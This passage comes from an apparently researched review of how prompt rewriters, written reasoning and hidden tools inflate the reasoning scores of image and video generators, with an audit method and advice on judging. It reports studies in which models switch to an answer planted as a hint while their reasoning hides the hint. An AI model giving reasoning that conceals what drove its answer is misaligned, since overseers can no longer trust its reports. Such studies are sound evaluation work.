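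These scores don't measure what a model can do in one pass. Balter and colleagues don't specify whether the models could write out steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced at least ten times as many tokens as the others, which suggests it wrote out a lot of working. They also didn't edit activations to test for causation. They did train adapters that pushed two Qwen models towards a particular method, such as column multiplication. In 432 comparisons with the smaller model, this turned 113 right answers wrong and one wrong answer right.

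### Steps on the page

Written steps help because everything a language model writes becomes part of its input. If q is the question and s₁ to sₙ are the steps, the model chooses its answer a from the probabilities

p(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ)

Once the model has written "B = 5", a later pass can use the 5 without working it out again. The written steps are conditioning that the model makes for itself. A rewritten prompt helps a generator in the same way, though another model usually writes it. Written reasoning can make a large difference. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Rodríguez Salgado's mazes with it but failed most of them without it.

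A model might, though, find the answer first and then write steps it didn't use to find it. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a common name for written reasoning), using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". For every layer and every position in the text, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from the model's activations.

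Across nine models, the best probe recovered the final answer in only 18% to 26% of cases before the steps began, compared with 93% to 100% once the models were writing them. Probes recovered the intermediate value, B, in 29% to 67% of cases before the steps began. The partial answers generally became readable shortly before the model wrote them.

Kudo and colleagues then patched activations from one problem into the model's run on another. Patching at the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the first problem, while patching at the question had little effect. The final answer therefore depended on the written steps, mostly the latest ones.

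This doesn't conflict with the finding that Gemma has its whole answer ready before the first digit. Gemma had to reply with only a number, so it needed the answer by then. Kudo and colleagues showed their models three worked examples with steps, so the models could do the calculation later. Their sums also had single-digit results, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated way.

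A model may simply copy its final answer from its written steps. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) took school word problems that small models had solved with written steps, changed those steps, and had the models give only the final answer.

| Working the model receives | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 100% | 99.6% |
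| Correct, but with a wrong number as the answer | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct, but cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% |
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% |

This combines the wrong-answer test, which has not yet turned up for image generators, with a version of the deletion test. When correct working ended in a wrong number, both models copied that number more than 90% of the time. They did better when there was no number to copy, so they could sometimes finish the problem themselves. They copied a wrong number much less often when "Note:" introduced it, so copying depended on the number looking like an answer. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied a planted number at most about 30% of the time.

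A model that copies its final number from earlier steps may still have calculated it while writing those steps, as the models Kudo and colleagues studied did. Writing out steps can also cause errors. In the post-training study, one version of the model reached a wrong answer in its written working on ten additions that it got right without any working.

### Answers that come from a hint

Written reasoning can also hide where an answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer. In one, the prompt shapes the written steps, which lead to the answer. In the other, a hint in the prompt affects the answer directly, and the steps don't reveal the hint's influence.

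*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) created examples of the hidden route. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and added the hint "I think the answer is [correct answer] but I'm not sure". They kept the cases in which the model then switched to that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. They discarded only three cases for mentioning it. In the rest, the text looked like an ordinary solution.

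Some of these switches may have been luck, since a model can get a question right on a second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) makes this less likely by planting a wrong answer in open-ended questions that the model normally gets right, because a model is unlikely to arrive at that particular wrong answer by chance. It then counts how many of the resulting switches the written reasoning mentions.

Written steps seem more trustworthy when the model needs them to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, notes that reasoning tends to reflect the real process when the task is too hard without it. In other cases, models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. This fits the results of Kudo and colleagues, who used problems that took several steps.

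If the request to a unified model already contained the answer 45, a tidy derivation of 45 in the model's "thinking" text is therefore weak evidence of calculation. Testing the text module also requires keeping the answer out of its input.

### The Tower of Hanoi, by hand and by program

In June 2025, a dispute began over what it means when a model can't carry out a long procedure in writing but can write a program that does. In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on puzzles of adjustable length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

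Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at eight (255 moves). Every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero on all four of the study's puzzles. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limits in exact computation and fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

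In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the tests were at fault. He credits the language model Claude Opus with writing most of this reply. A full list of moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution, they wrote one with "very high accuracy", though he acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them.

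The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the one about length is weaker. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He suggests that the models stop early to keep their answers short, and quotes an output that includes this explanation. But Claude also made wrong moves partway through its lists, which stopping early doesn't explain. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) split the puzzle into smaller parts, and models still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

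A small error rate could explain much of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish 31 moves without a mistake about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. A constant error rate isn't the whole explanation, though, because Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10.

The program shows that a model can state the method, which it may have recalled, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. The interpreter then makes the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had already given the models the method, and it didn't help, so the models' difficulty was in carrying it out. The two results can therefore both be right, because these models could describe the procedure but couldn't reliably follow it for hundreds of written steps. Whether that is a limit on "reasoning" depends on whether the word includes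 carrying out the steps.

The same distinction matters for mathematics scores with and without tools. Suppose a model solves 80% of a test in writing and 95% with a code runner. The extra 15 points depend on the code runner, even though the model wrote the code. A small gap could mean that the model calculates well, or that the test needs little calculation. Without the tool-free score, a high score is weak evidence that the model itself is good at arithmetic. Bai and colleagues caution that some commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be using tools. Even the 80% score depends on steps the model wrote out, so it would overstate what the same network could do as a text encoder.

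## How can hidden rewriters and tools be found?

To score a model without rewriters or tools, a tester has to know which ones are running and be able to stop them. That is fairly easy with an open model, because the tester runs every part. With a closed system, the company runs them, so outsiders have to rely on its documentation and whatever the service returns with the picture. Closed systems matter because so many people use them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

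### What the companies document

OpenAI offers developers two ways to request a picture. In the Responses API, a chat model first revises the prompt, and the service returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", according to OpenAI's guide to the tool. A tester who uploads the card with 17 + 28 can check that field to see whether the chat model wrote 45. In the Image API, the developer selects an image model by name and sends it the prompt. OpenAI describes automatic revision only for the Responses API.

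So a tester may be able to bypass the chat model, but the image model can still plan the picture. Developers can choose a low, medium or high level of planning for GPT-Image-2.6. The default is high, and OpenAI lists no setting that turns planning off. It doesn't say whether the plan is text.

Some of the text sent to an image model may also stay hidden. When a developer marks an area to edit with a mask, OpenAI sends the model extra instructions. If a reply from the Image API contains no revised prompt, that doesn't prove the prompt was left unchanged. The reference for a third-party programming library, Docs.rs' *openai-client-base 0.13.0*, lists the revised prompt field as applying only to DALL-E 3.

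Google's current image models reason before they draw. According to Google's documentation, as quoted by the third-party vendor APIYI, thinking is on by default in Gemini 3 image models and developers can't disable it. In the same passage, Google describes interim images that the model makes to test composition and logic. The thinking therefore includes images as well as text, and a correct answer could first appear in a draft image. APIYI found that the service returns these drafts, so a tester could check them for the answer.

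The original Nano Banana may work differently. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana)* lists thinking as unsupported for that model. This may only mean that developers can't request it, but the listing casts doubt on whether written reasoning explains why fuller prompts barely changed Nano Banana's scores in T2I-ReasonBench.

Google Cloud describes a rewriter for Veo that adds "video description, camera motions, transcription, and sound effects". A rewriter that writes out what a speaker says could easily include an answer, although solving the user's problem isn't on that list.

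| System | Text step before drawing | Can users turn it off? | Can users read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | A chat model revises the prompt | Not within the tool, but the Image API may bypass it | Yes |
| OpenAI, Image API (GPT-Image-2.6) | Planning, possibly in text | No, only reduce it | No way described |
| Gemini 3 image models | Thinking, with draft pictures | No | The drafts, according to APIYI |
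| Veo | Gemini expands the prompt | Instructions cover only Veo 2 | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |
| Alibaba's hosted models | A built-in rewriter expands the prompt | Yes | Yes for Wan 2.5, but users can't edit it |

Alibaba's "prompt_extend" setting raised the scores of image and video models from zero to as much as 91.7% in tests by Chu and colleagues.

### Which systems can search or run code

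Web search is well documented. OpenAI includes it in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, and Google lets developers connect its image models to Google Search, including image search. One of Google's sample prompts is for a miniature London with the current weather, which a model could get right from its training data only by luck. In Google's sample code, the developer has to name the search tool in the request, so leaving it out should keep search off.

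It is less clear whether these systems run code. Google lists code execution and search as unsupported for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and OpenAI doesn't name code execution among the tools of its thinking mode. According to the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, image models can't create and execute code in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks. But that judgement about a serious risk doesn't rule out a language model running one line of Python before it writes a prompt.

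A hidden tool hardly matters for a card with a two-digit sum, because a current language model doesn't need a calculator for that. It matters more for long multiplication or for a card that asks for the output of a program.

### Closed systems in published tests

Chu and colleagues include three closed systems but report only their scores with the language model running: 98.0% for GPT-Image-2.5, 94.1% for Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 92.0% for Nano-Banana-2.1. They put dashes in the columns for the fixed instruction alone and for the prompt with its answer deleted. This is better than guessing because readers can see which comparison is missing.

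Chu and colleagues explain the dashes by saying that the commercial systems always run their language model. With OpenAI, whether the language model runs depends on how the request is sent. A developer can send the card straight to the image model, although that model may then do its own planning. In describing the commercial systems, Chu and colleagues don't say how they sent their requests or whether they used the Sunburst or Flare version of GPT-Image-2.5.

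Yang and colleagues exclude closed systems from UReason because it is unclear whether a system such as Nano Banana Pro is a single model trained end to end. Their method also requires control over the text that reaches the generator. Excluding these systems avoids a comparison that might be meaningless, but UReason's results don't show whether the most widely used systems have the same weakness as BAGEL.

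The closed systems' scores on separate tasks offer some indirect evidence about whether they use hidden rewriters or tools. The table compares these scores with those of FLUX.3-klein, an open model that scored zero on every task without its rewriter.

| Task | GPT-Image-2.5 | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | Nano-Banana-2.1 | FLUX.3-klein with rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a string | 100% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
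| Apply a rule to a word | 95% | 88% | 88% | 63% |
| Find a word in a passage | 100% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| Answer a question about a scene | 98% | 93% | 98% | 87% |
| Work out a sum | 100% | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| Answer a rephrased factual question | 95% | 93% | 93% | 92% |

The closed systems did about as well on sums as on copying. This is the expected result if a language model solved every card and the generator drew the results. Generators working without text help have shown a very different pattern. SenseNova, for example, copied most strings but solved almost no sums.

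Still, this is weak evidence, because the scores are so close to 100% that a generator able to do both tasks well would get similar results. Good copying also doesn't show that a generator reads the card itself. FLUX.3-klein copied 97% of the strings with its rewriter and none without it, so the rewriter must have transcribed them.

Chu and colleagues also cite a diagnostic study by Yan and colleagues (2025), who found evidence that GPT-4o uses a language model followed by an image decoder. This supports Chu and colleagues' reading of OpenAI's design, but GPT-4o is an older system.

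### Wrong working beside right answers

Sora-2 is another closed system, and Tong and colleagues looked for clues in the working it wrote on screen. They took 115 videos in which both the picture and the voice gave the correct answer, then judged the written steps by hand. Sixteen videos (13.91%) showed completely correct working. In 50 (43.48%), the working was unreadable or its logic was wrong. The other 49 had sound logic with writing errors, showed no working, or answered a question that needed none.

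If Sora-2 had found its answers by writing out these steps, wrong steps should usually have led to wrong answers. Guessing can't produce many correct answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation too, since Sora-2 did about as well on problems with new numbers. So the answers probably came from somewhere other than the visible working, and a language model that rewrites the prompt is an obvious candidate.

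The answer could also come from inside the generator, which might work it out in its layers and then draw something that merely looks like a solution. Language models can reach an answer before they write any steps, and the small pixel-only generators sometimes got sums right in a single picture. Bad working is therefore evidence that the answer wasn't calculated on the screen, but the generator may still have calculated it internally.

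The errors may also be mostly handwriting mistakes. Suppose a rewriter supplies both the answer and a full correct solution, and the generator draws each character correctly 99% of the time. It would then get a three-character answer right 97% of the time (0.99³), but 200 characters of working all right only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Tong and colleagues put unreadable working and wrong logic in one category, so we can't tell how many of the 50 videos contained a reasoning mistake.

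The 115 videos include no wrong answers, so it would help to compare them with videos that do. If the working was just as bad in those videos, its quality would seem to have little to do with how Sora-2 reached the result. If the wrong answers followed from clearly written but mistaken steps, the steps would look more like part of the process, or like a copy of a rewriter's mistake.

OpenAI used a similar format in the safety tests for its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. Its researchers took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models, had the image models draw a reasoning scratchpad and a final answer, and graded only the answer. That makes sense for deciding whether a product is dangerous, because the harm is the same whichever component had the knowledge. But grading the scratchpad as well would have produced the kind of comparison that is missing for Sora-2.

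### From Wan 2.5 to Sora-2

Tong and colleagues' other argument is an analogy. Wan 2.5 could hardly answer anything without its rewriter, so Sora-2's answers may come from a rewriter too. They rightly present this as speculation, because Alibaba and OpenAI built the two systems separately and Wan 2.5's results show only that a rewriter can produce such answers.

The analogy has become stronger since then because Chu and colleagues found the same pattern in many more systems. They tested 11 image and video models without a rewriter, and none scored above 1.4%. But even if these 11 were a random sample, up to about 24% of all such models could be exceptions, since at that rate a sample of 11 would still contain none about one time in twenty (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

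The 11 models aren't a random sample. Five come from Alibaba, and the developers of all 11 let outsiders remove the rewriter. The generators in the leading closed systems could be better at mathematics without a rewriter, for example because their developers trained them on far more of it. By analogy with the 11 models, a rewriter is the most likely source of Sora-2's mathematics answers, but someone would have to see the prompts that Sora-2's generator received to confirm this.

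### A tool-use audit

A tool-use audit checks which rewriters, calculators, code runners and searches ran before an answer appeared, and what they supplied. It works best on an open model, but a tester can do parts of it on a closed one.

The tester starts by listing every component, with its version and settings. For a picture from OpenAI, the list covers the interface, the chat model (if any), the image model and the planning level. The name "GPT-Image-2.5" alone isn't enough to repeat a test. Versions also change quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, 2026, about three weeks before the date on Chu and colleagues' paper on GPT-Image-2.5.

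Next, the tester records the text that each component receives and produces, including tool requests and their results. Short instructions help because Google Cloud returns a rewritten Veo prompt only when the original is under a length limit. The fixed instruction on Chu and colleagues' cards has 14 words, well under that limit. It stays short however hard the problem is, because the question is printed on the card. The tester would first have to confirm that the newer Veo models also return the rewritten prompt.

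The tester then blocks network access and code execution. An open model can run on a computer with no internet connection and no Python interpreter available to it. With a closed system, the tester can leave optional tools out of the request but cannot control the company's servers.

A tester can probe for hidden tools by asking for something that only a tool could supply. To test for search, the tester could ask for the current weather in a particular town. To test for code execution, the tester could supply a piece of text and ask for the first eight characters of its SHA-256 hash, a string that a program computes from the text. Those eight characters have more than four billion possible values, and working out the right one by hand takes thousands of small steps. A correct reply would be strong evidence of a tool, but a wrong one would show little, because the system might have a tool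 and not use it.

Researchers often publish benchmark questions and answers online, so a language model with live search could find the answer to a question and pass it to the generator. In a log, this might appear as a query that repeats the question word for word, followed by a visit to the benchmark's page. The tester can block that page, but copies may exist elsewhere. It is safer to make new sums with random numbers and keep them offline until the test is over.

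Next, the tester runs the same items again with the same seed, changing one component at a time. Before changing anything, the tester should do two runs with identical settings to see how much the output varies on its own. On Alibaba's interface, repeated pictures differed by at most 0.55 grey levels on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. For Veo, Google Cloud also offers a seed that steers the model towards the same video. But a seed may fix only the generator's noise, and the picture can still change if the rewriter produces different text each time, so the tester needs the rewritten prompts from both runs.

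OpenAI doesn't list a seed among the output options for its image tool, so a tester would have to compare success rates over many pictures. With 100 cards in each condition and a success rate of around 50%, a gap of up to about 14 points could easily be chance. Chu and colleagues found much larger effects when they switched off rewriters.

The next step is to search the logs for the answer in every form, counting only text from before the picture. A remark that the chat model adds after seeing the finished card doesn't explain how 45 got there. Short answers also cause false alarms, since a prompt might mention a 45-degree angle. To estimate how often this happens, the tester can search each log for the answer to a different card. If the correct answer appears in a share m of the logs and an unrelated one in a share b, the share that really contains the answer is roughly

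s = (m − b) / (1 − b)

For example, if m = 92% and b = 10%, s is about 91%, assuming that chance matches are equally common for right and unrelated answers.

The tester should then compare how often the system succeeds when the log contains the answer and when it doesn't, as Chu and colleagues did with SenseNova's written thoughts. For OpenAI's image tool, the tester can already do this without the company's help by reading the "revised_prompt" field. The tester could also delete the answer from the revised prompt and send the rest, with the card, through the Image API. The image model could still plan internally, so a correct result wouldn't show that the part that draws had done the sum. A failure on cards that the system normally solves would be more informative.

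Finally, the tester reports what they could not observe. "No answer found in the revised prompt; planning not visible" is a useful result, but "no assistance" would claim too much. Even a complete text log can miss an answer that a text encoder passes on as vectors, as SubText's encoder could.

### What makers could disclose

Companies have reasons not to publish a rewriter's instructions or let users turn it off. Good instructions take work to develop, and competitors could copy them. Users who turn the rewriter off may get worse pictures and blame the model.

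Safety is another reason. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. On prompts designed to get forbidden pictures, 6.7% of the images from thinking mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% of those from the ordinary mode. A company might reasonably worry about letting users remove this step or publishing text that shows how to get around it.

However, OpenAI's own figures weaken this argument. Its filters also check the finished images, and after those checks about 0.8% of images from thinking mode were unsafe and undetected, compared with 0.9% from the ordinary mode. OpenAI could therefore offer the ordinary mode with almost the same share of unsafe images getting through. It also already returns revised prompts to developers, so it evidently considers showing that text acceptable.

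To find out whether text supplied the answer, a tester mainly needs the exact text that reached the generator, a list of tool calls with their results, and the versions of all components. To find out what the generator does without that text, the tester also needs a setting that sends an edited prompt to the generator unchanged. The company could keep its safety filters on and give this access only to approved researchers. The audit wouldn't require the rewriter's secret instructions or any model's weights.

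If even that is too much, the company could run the search itself. A tester would send the cards first and the list of correct answers only after the pictures came back. The company would then report how many of its internal prompts had contained the right answer before drawing began. Outsiders would have to trust the count unless an independent auditor checked a sample of the logs, but they would at least have a number, which Chu and colleagues could not report.

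## Do the scores measure what they are taken to measure?

Even when a tester knows which rewriters and tools ran, the score depends on how the tester marks the output. A lenient rule can credit a generator with sums it didn't get right, which would look like calculation, while a strict rule can miss sums that it got right.

### Which part of the clip counts

A tester can look for the answer in any frame of a video. Chu and colleagues read eight evenly spaced frames from each clip. Their main scores use the last frame, but they also report how often at least one of the eight showed the correct answer.

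| Model | Last frame | Any of eight frames |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0, rewriter on | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| OmniWeaving, rewritten prompt | 24.0% | 28.8% |
| Cosmos3, rewritten prompt | 13.6% | 17.4% |
| Wan 3.0, rewriter off | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Each row scores the same clips in two ways, so chance can't explain the differences. If Wan 3.0 was tested on 60 cards, as its scores suggest, 55 clips showed the right answer at some point, and five of those no longer showed it at the end.

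With the rewriter off, the any-frame rule raises the score from zero to one correct clip out of 60. Chu and colleagues don't say which task that clip came from. If it came from a Copy card, it had nothing to do with calculation. It could also be an accident, since Wan 3.0 scribbled things like "17" in some of the boxes. A tester who finds a single success should watch the clip before drawing conclusions.

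The any-frame rule is far more likely to credit a random answer on multiple-choice questions. If a clip flickered at random among five options, at least one of eight independent frames would show the right one 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸).

On the hidden-arc puzzle, Tong and colleagues raised Sora-2's score for a single clip from 56% to 68% by taking a vote across many frames instead of reading only the last one. The vote leaves out frames that show no option, so a mark that appears in only one sampled frame can decide the result.

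They marked another set of puzzles, about patterns of colour and size, on the "best" frame, the one that differed least from the correct solution. This method uses the answer key to choose the frame, so a clip that drifts through several patterns gets credit for the closest one. On the other hand, the language models had multiple-choice options on half of these tasks, and Sora-2 didn't.

The headline scores for written problems are based on the voice. Sora-2 averaged 67.8% by voice and 57.0% by last frame across 13 tests. Each of these choices has a reason, such as the colour bars that spoil some endings, but all of the choices favour Sora-2.

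Whether the last frame or the voice is scored can change which model comes first. On a smaller set of GSM8K problems, Veo 3.1 led Sora-2 by 80.0% to 76.7% on the last frame, but Sora-2 led by 100% to 93.3% on the voice. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 30 problems, so the leads would be one problem and two.

Some of the prompts never asked for speech. The prompt for MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, asked only for a video showing the solution process. Veo 3.1 scored 45% on the last frame and 5% on the voice. The voice score may be low because its videos often had no spoken answer.

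### What the judge knows

Chu and colleagues used a judge that transcribes the answer box without seeing the question or the correct answer. Such a judge mostly errs by marking correct answers wrong, for example when it reads a badly drawn 45 as 46.

Misreading is a risk for a study whose main finding is a column of zeros, and Chu and colleagues don't report checking the transcriptions against human readings. But misreading can't explain much here, because three of the video models left the box empty in 88% to 98% of frames when the prompt wasn't rewritten.

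Tong and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, both the question and the correct answer. A judge that knows the answer is 45 may read an unclear mark as 45, so the main risk is that bad answers pass. They also told GPT-4o to be "strict but reasonable" with pictures and to fail any frame that marked two different answers, but to be lenient about phrasing in speech and accept an answer that the transcript "clearly implies". Part of Sora-2's advantage in speech may therefore come from more lenient marking.

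GPT-4o's grading errors can't account for the whole gap between Sora-2's frame and spoken scores on GSM8K. People disagreed with GPT-4o on only about 10% of the frames they checked. Even if every disagreement was a correct frame that GPT-4o had marked wrong, and the same rate held for GSM8K, Sora-2's frame score there would rise only from 75.7% to about 86%, still below its spoken score of 98.9%.

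A judge with the correct answer can also be more accurate. *ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass-or-fail marks for generated pictures with those of human experts. They agreed 78.6% of the time when Gemini had a reference solution and 70.5% when it didn't. Many of the benchmark's tasks are jigsaws, mazes and science questions, where the judge may not know what a correct picture looks like. With a sum, the judge only has to read a number, and a program can compare it with the correct answer.

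The effect of judging errors depends on the true success rate p. If the judge fails a share m of correct answers and passes a share f of wrong ones, the reported score is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a generator solves nothing, p is zero and its reported score is f, so a judge that passes 4% of wrong answers would give it a score of 4%. False passes therefore matter most in answer-free tests, where the main question is whether the score is above zero.

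### Two ways to mark a Sudoku

*MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image and video models, shows how much two judges can disagree. It scored Sudoku solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the correct answers, and with a program that reads each digit and checks the grid. A solution had to be complete and correct, with the given digits unchanged.

| Model and puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Digit-reading program |
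|---|---|---|
| Sora-2, 9×9, hard | 7.14% | 0% |
| Sora-2, 9×9, easy | 4.26% | 0% |
| Veo 3, 4×4, easy | 1.20% | 0% |
| Nano Banana, 4×4, easy | 0% | 32.80% |
| Nano Banana Pro, 4×4, easy | 0% | 14.00% |

Gemini was more lenient than the program with Sora-2, passing some videos that the program failed, but stricter with Nano Banana, failing every easy 4×4 puzzle even though the program found about a third of them correct. Cai and colleagues write that the program gives lower scores for all models, but their figures for Nano Banana show the opposite. They also give conflicting accounts of which method produced their headline Sudoku scores, although Sora-2's score of zero matches only the program's results.

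The program is probably the better judge, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. People agreed with it on 100% of the videos they checked. However, those videos came from three models that failed every puzzle, which makes agreement easy. Cai and colleagues don't report a similar check on the image models, which had some successes.

Veo 3's score of zero also contrasts with its result in the study by Wiedemer and colleagues, where it completed a 4×4 Sudoku in two thirds of its clips. They used one puzzle and judged the twelve clips themselves. Cai and colleagues used 150 puzzles of that size and failed a video if a given digit changed in any frame. One misread digit in one of 192 frames could therefore fail a good clip, but Veo 3 filled in fewer than 28% of the empty cells correctly by the last frame, so the rule isn't the main reason it failed.

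### What 100 problems can show

Even with a perfect judge, the score has sampling error, because another set of problems would give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true success rate. The method used to calculate it produces a range that contains the true rate in about 95% of samples.

The simplest formula works badly near zero. For 2 correct answers out of 100, it gives a range that starts below 0%. The Wilson interval avoids this. If p is the share correct, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96, its two ends are

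(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 4 correct out of 100, the formula gives (0.0592 ± 0.0429) / 1.0384, or about 1.6% to 9.8%. The table applies it to the terminal sums that Zhuge and colleagues used.

| Model | Correct out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 before training | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Trained terminal model | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% |
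| Sora 2 | 71 | 61.5% to 79.0% |
| Trained terminal model, fuller prompts | 83 | 74.5% to 89.1% |

The ranges for scores of 2 and 4 overlap almost completely, so the scores don't show which model is better. Comparing the models problem by problem wouldn't help either. At most six problems were solved by only one model, four by the trained model and two by Veo. Two equally good models would split six such problems at least that unevenly 69% of the time.

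The rise from 4 to 83 is far too large to be chance. However, the interval accounts only for chance in the choice of test problems, not for a biased judge, and it can't show whether the extra 79 correct answers were calculated or copied.

### The same problems with new numbers

To find out whether Sora-2 had memorised test questions, Tong and colleagues had language models write a variant of each of the 185 GSM8K problems and 100 MATH-500 problems in their sample. Each variant kept the structure of the solution but changed the numbers, and sometimes the story.

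| Test | Last frame, original | Last frame, new | Voice, original | Voice, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.4% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

If Sora-2 had been reproducing memorised answers, it should have scored clearly lower on the new problems. Its scores stayed about the same, and even the eight-point rise could easily be chance. With 100 problems, a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance, so the check could have missed a small effect. But it does rule out memorised test items as the source of most of the correct answers.

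Tong and colleagues say this result suggests that Sora-2's performance comes from "its inherent ability". That goes too far, because they later suspect the prompt rewriter of doing the mathematics, and it would also pass a test with new numbers. Such tests are therefore most useful when combined with answer-free conditioning.

### Correct endings and correct working

Benchmarks that generate fresh problems largely avoid memorised items, but they can still reward copying. *V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests six video models on several kinds of reasoning. One group of tasks covers sums, the output of short programs, Sudoku and noughts and crosses. Each arithmetic picture contains two or four sums, and the last frame must show the right answer to all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the answers from that frame, which also shows the questions.

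Sora-2 scored 72.00% on this group, Hailuo-02 46.86% and Veo 3.1 26.29%, while the other three models scored between 0.57% and 5.14%. Each model had five attempts at every item, and one success was enough, so the scores don't show how often a single clip succeeds. Sora-2's success rate per clip would be 22.5% if all items were equally hard (1 − 0.775⁵ ≈ 0.72), but 72% if it solved some items every time and the rest never.

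Luo and colleagues noticed that a clip can reach the correct ending through an impossible process. In one maze, a mouse reached the cheese by walking through walls. They therefore prefer tasks in which any mistake along the way makes the ending wrong. Such tasks don't help detect copying, because a copied answer of 45 looks the same as a calculated one.

They also suggest that video frames serve as checkpoints that help Veo 3.1 work through code. Their examples from Sora-2 offer little support for this, since longer clips didn't consistently produce better answers.

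Cai and colleagues mark mathematics problems more strictly, requiring both the steps and the final answer to be right. Sora-2 scored 10.56% and Veo 3 scored 10.61%. Sora-2's spoken answers scored over 90% on GSM8K and MATH-500, but much of the gap could come from the marking. If three quarters of Sora-2's on-screen answers are right and 14% of those have fully correct working, as in Tong and colleagues' sample, only about 10% would meet both requirements. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems.

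Nano Banana Pro scored 72.69% on the same test, close to the 74.14% that the language model Gemini 3 Pro scored in text. But correct working doesn't prove that the generator calculated, because a text module can write out the whole solution for the generator to draw, as Wan 2.5's rewriter did with the children in the park. Marking the working catches nonsensical steps, but it also gives full marks to a correct solution copied from a text module.

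Han and colleagues mark process and result separately. Sora 2 Pro scored 34.8 for the accuracy of its reasoning along the way and 10.1 for reaching the right result, and they describe such gaps in video models as an "Illusion of Reasoning". But the two scores use different scales, so a gap between them does not by itself show an illusion. The process score gives partial credit from 0 to 100, while the result is pass or fail. A model that got a third of the way through every puzzle would score about 33 for process and 0 for results.

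All three benchmarks tested the closed models with default or recommended settings, which normally include a rewriter for services such as Veo. Their main results don't include a comparison with rewriting switched off or with the answer deleted. Han and colleagues gave some image models an outside language model to plan the work in steps. Success rose from 16.3% to 22.3% for Nano Banana and from 13.4% to 19.7% for GPT-Image-1, but fell from 46.4% to 40.2% for Nano Banana Pro. The planner gave text-based help to systems that may already have some, so these results don't measure what the generators can do without it.

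### What a report should state

- Which frame, set of frames or soundtrack supplied the answer, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the scores.
- Whether the judge saw the question or the correct answer, and how often people agreed with it on right and wrong answers separately.
- The number of problems, the number of attempts at each, and a confidence interval.
- Whether the problems were new, and who wrote the answer key.
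- Whether a rewriter or text module was running, and the score when the conditioning contained no answer.
- The scores for copying a visible string and writing a supplied answer, so that readers can spot a floor effect.
- Separate marks for the final answer and the working.
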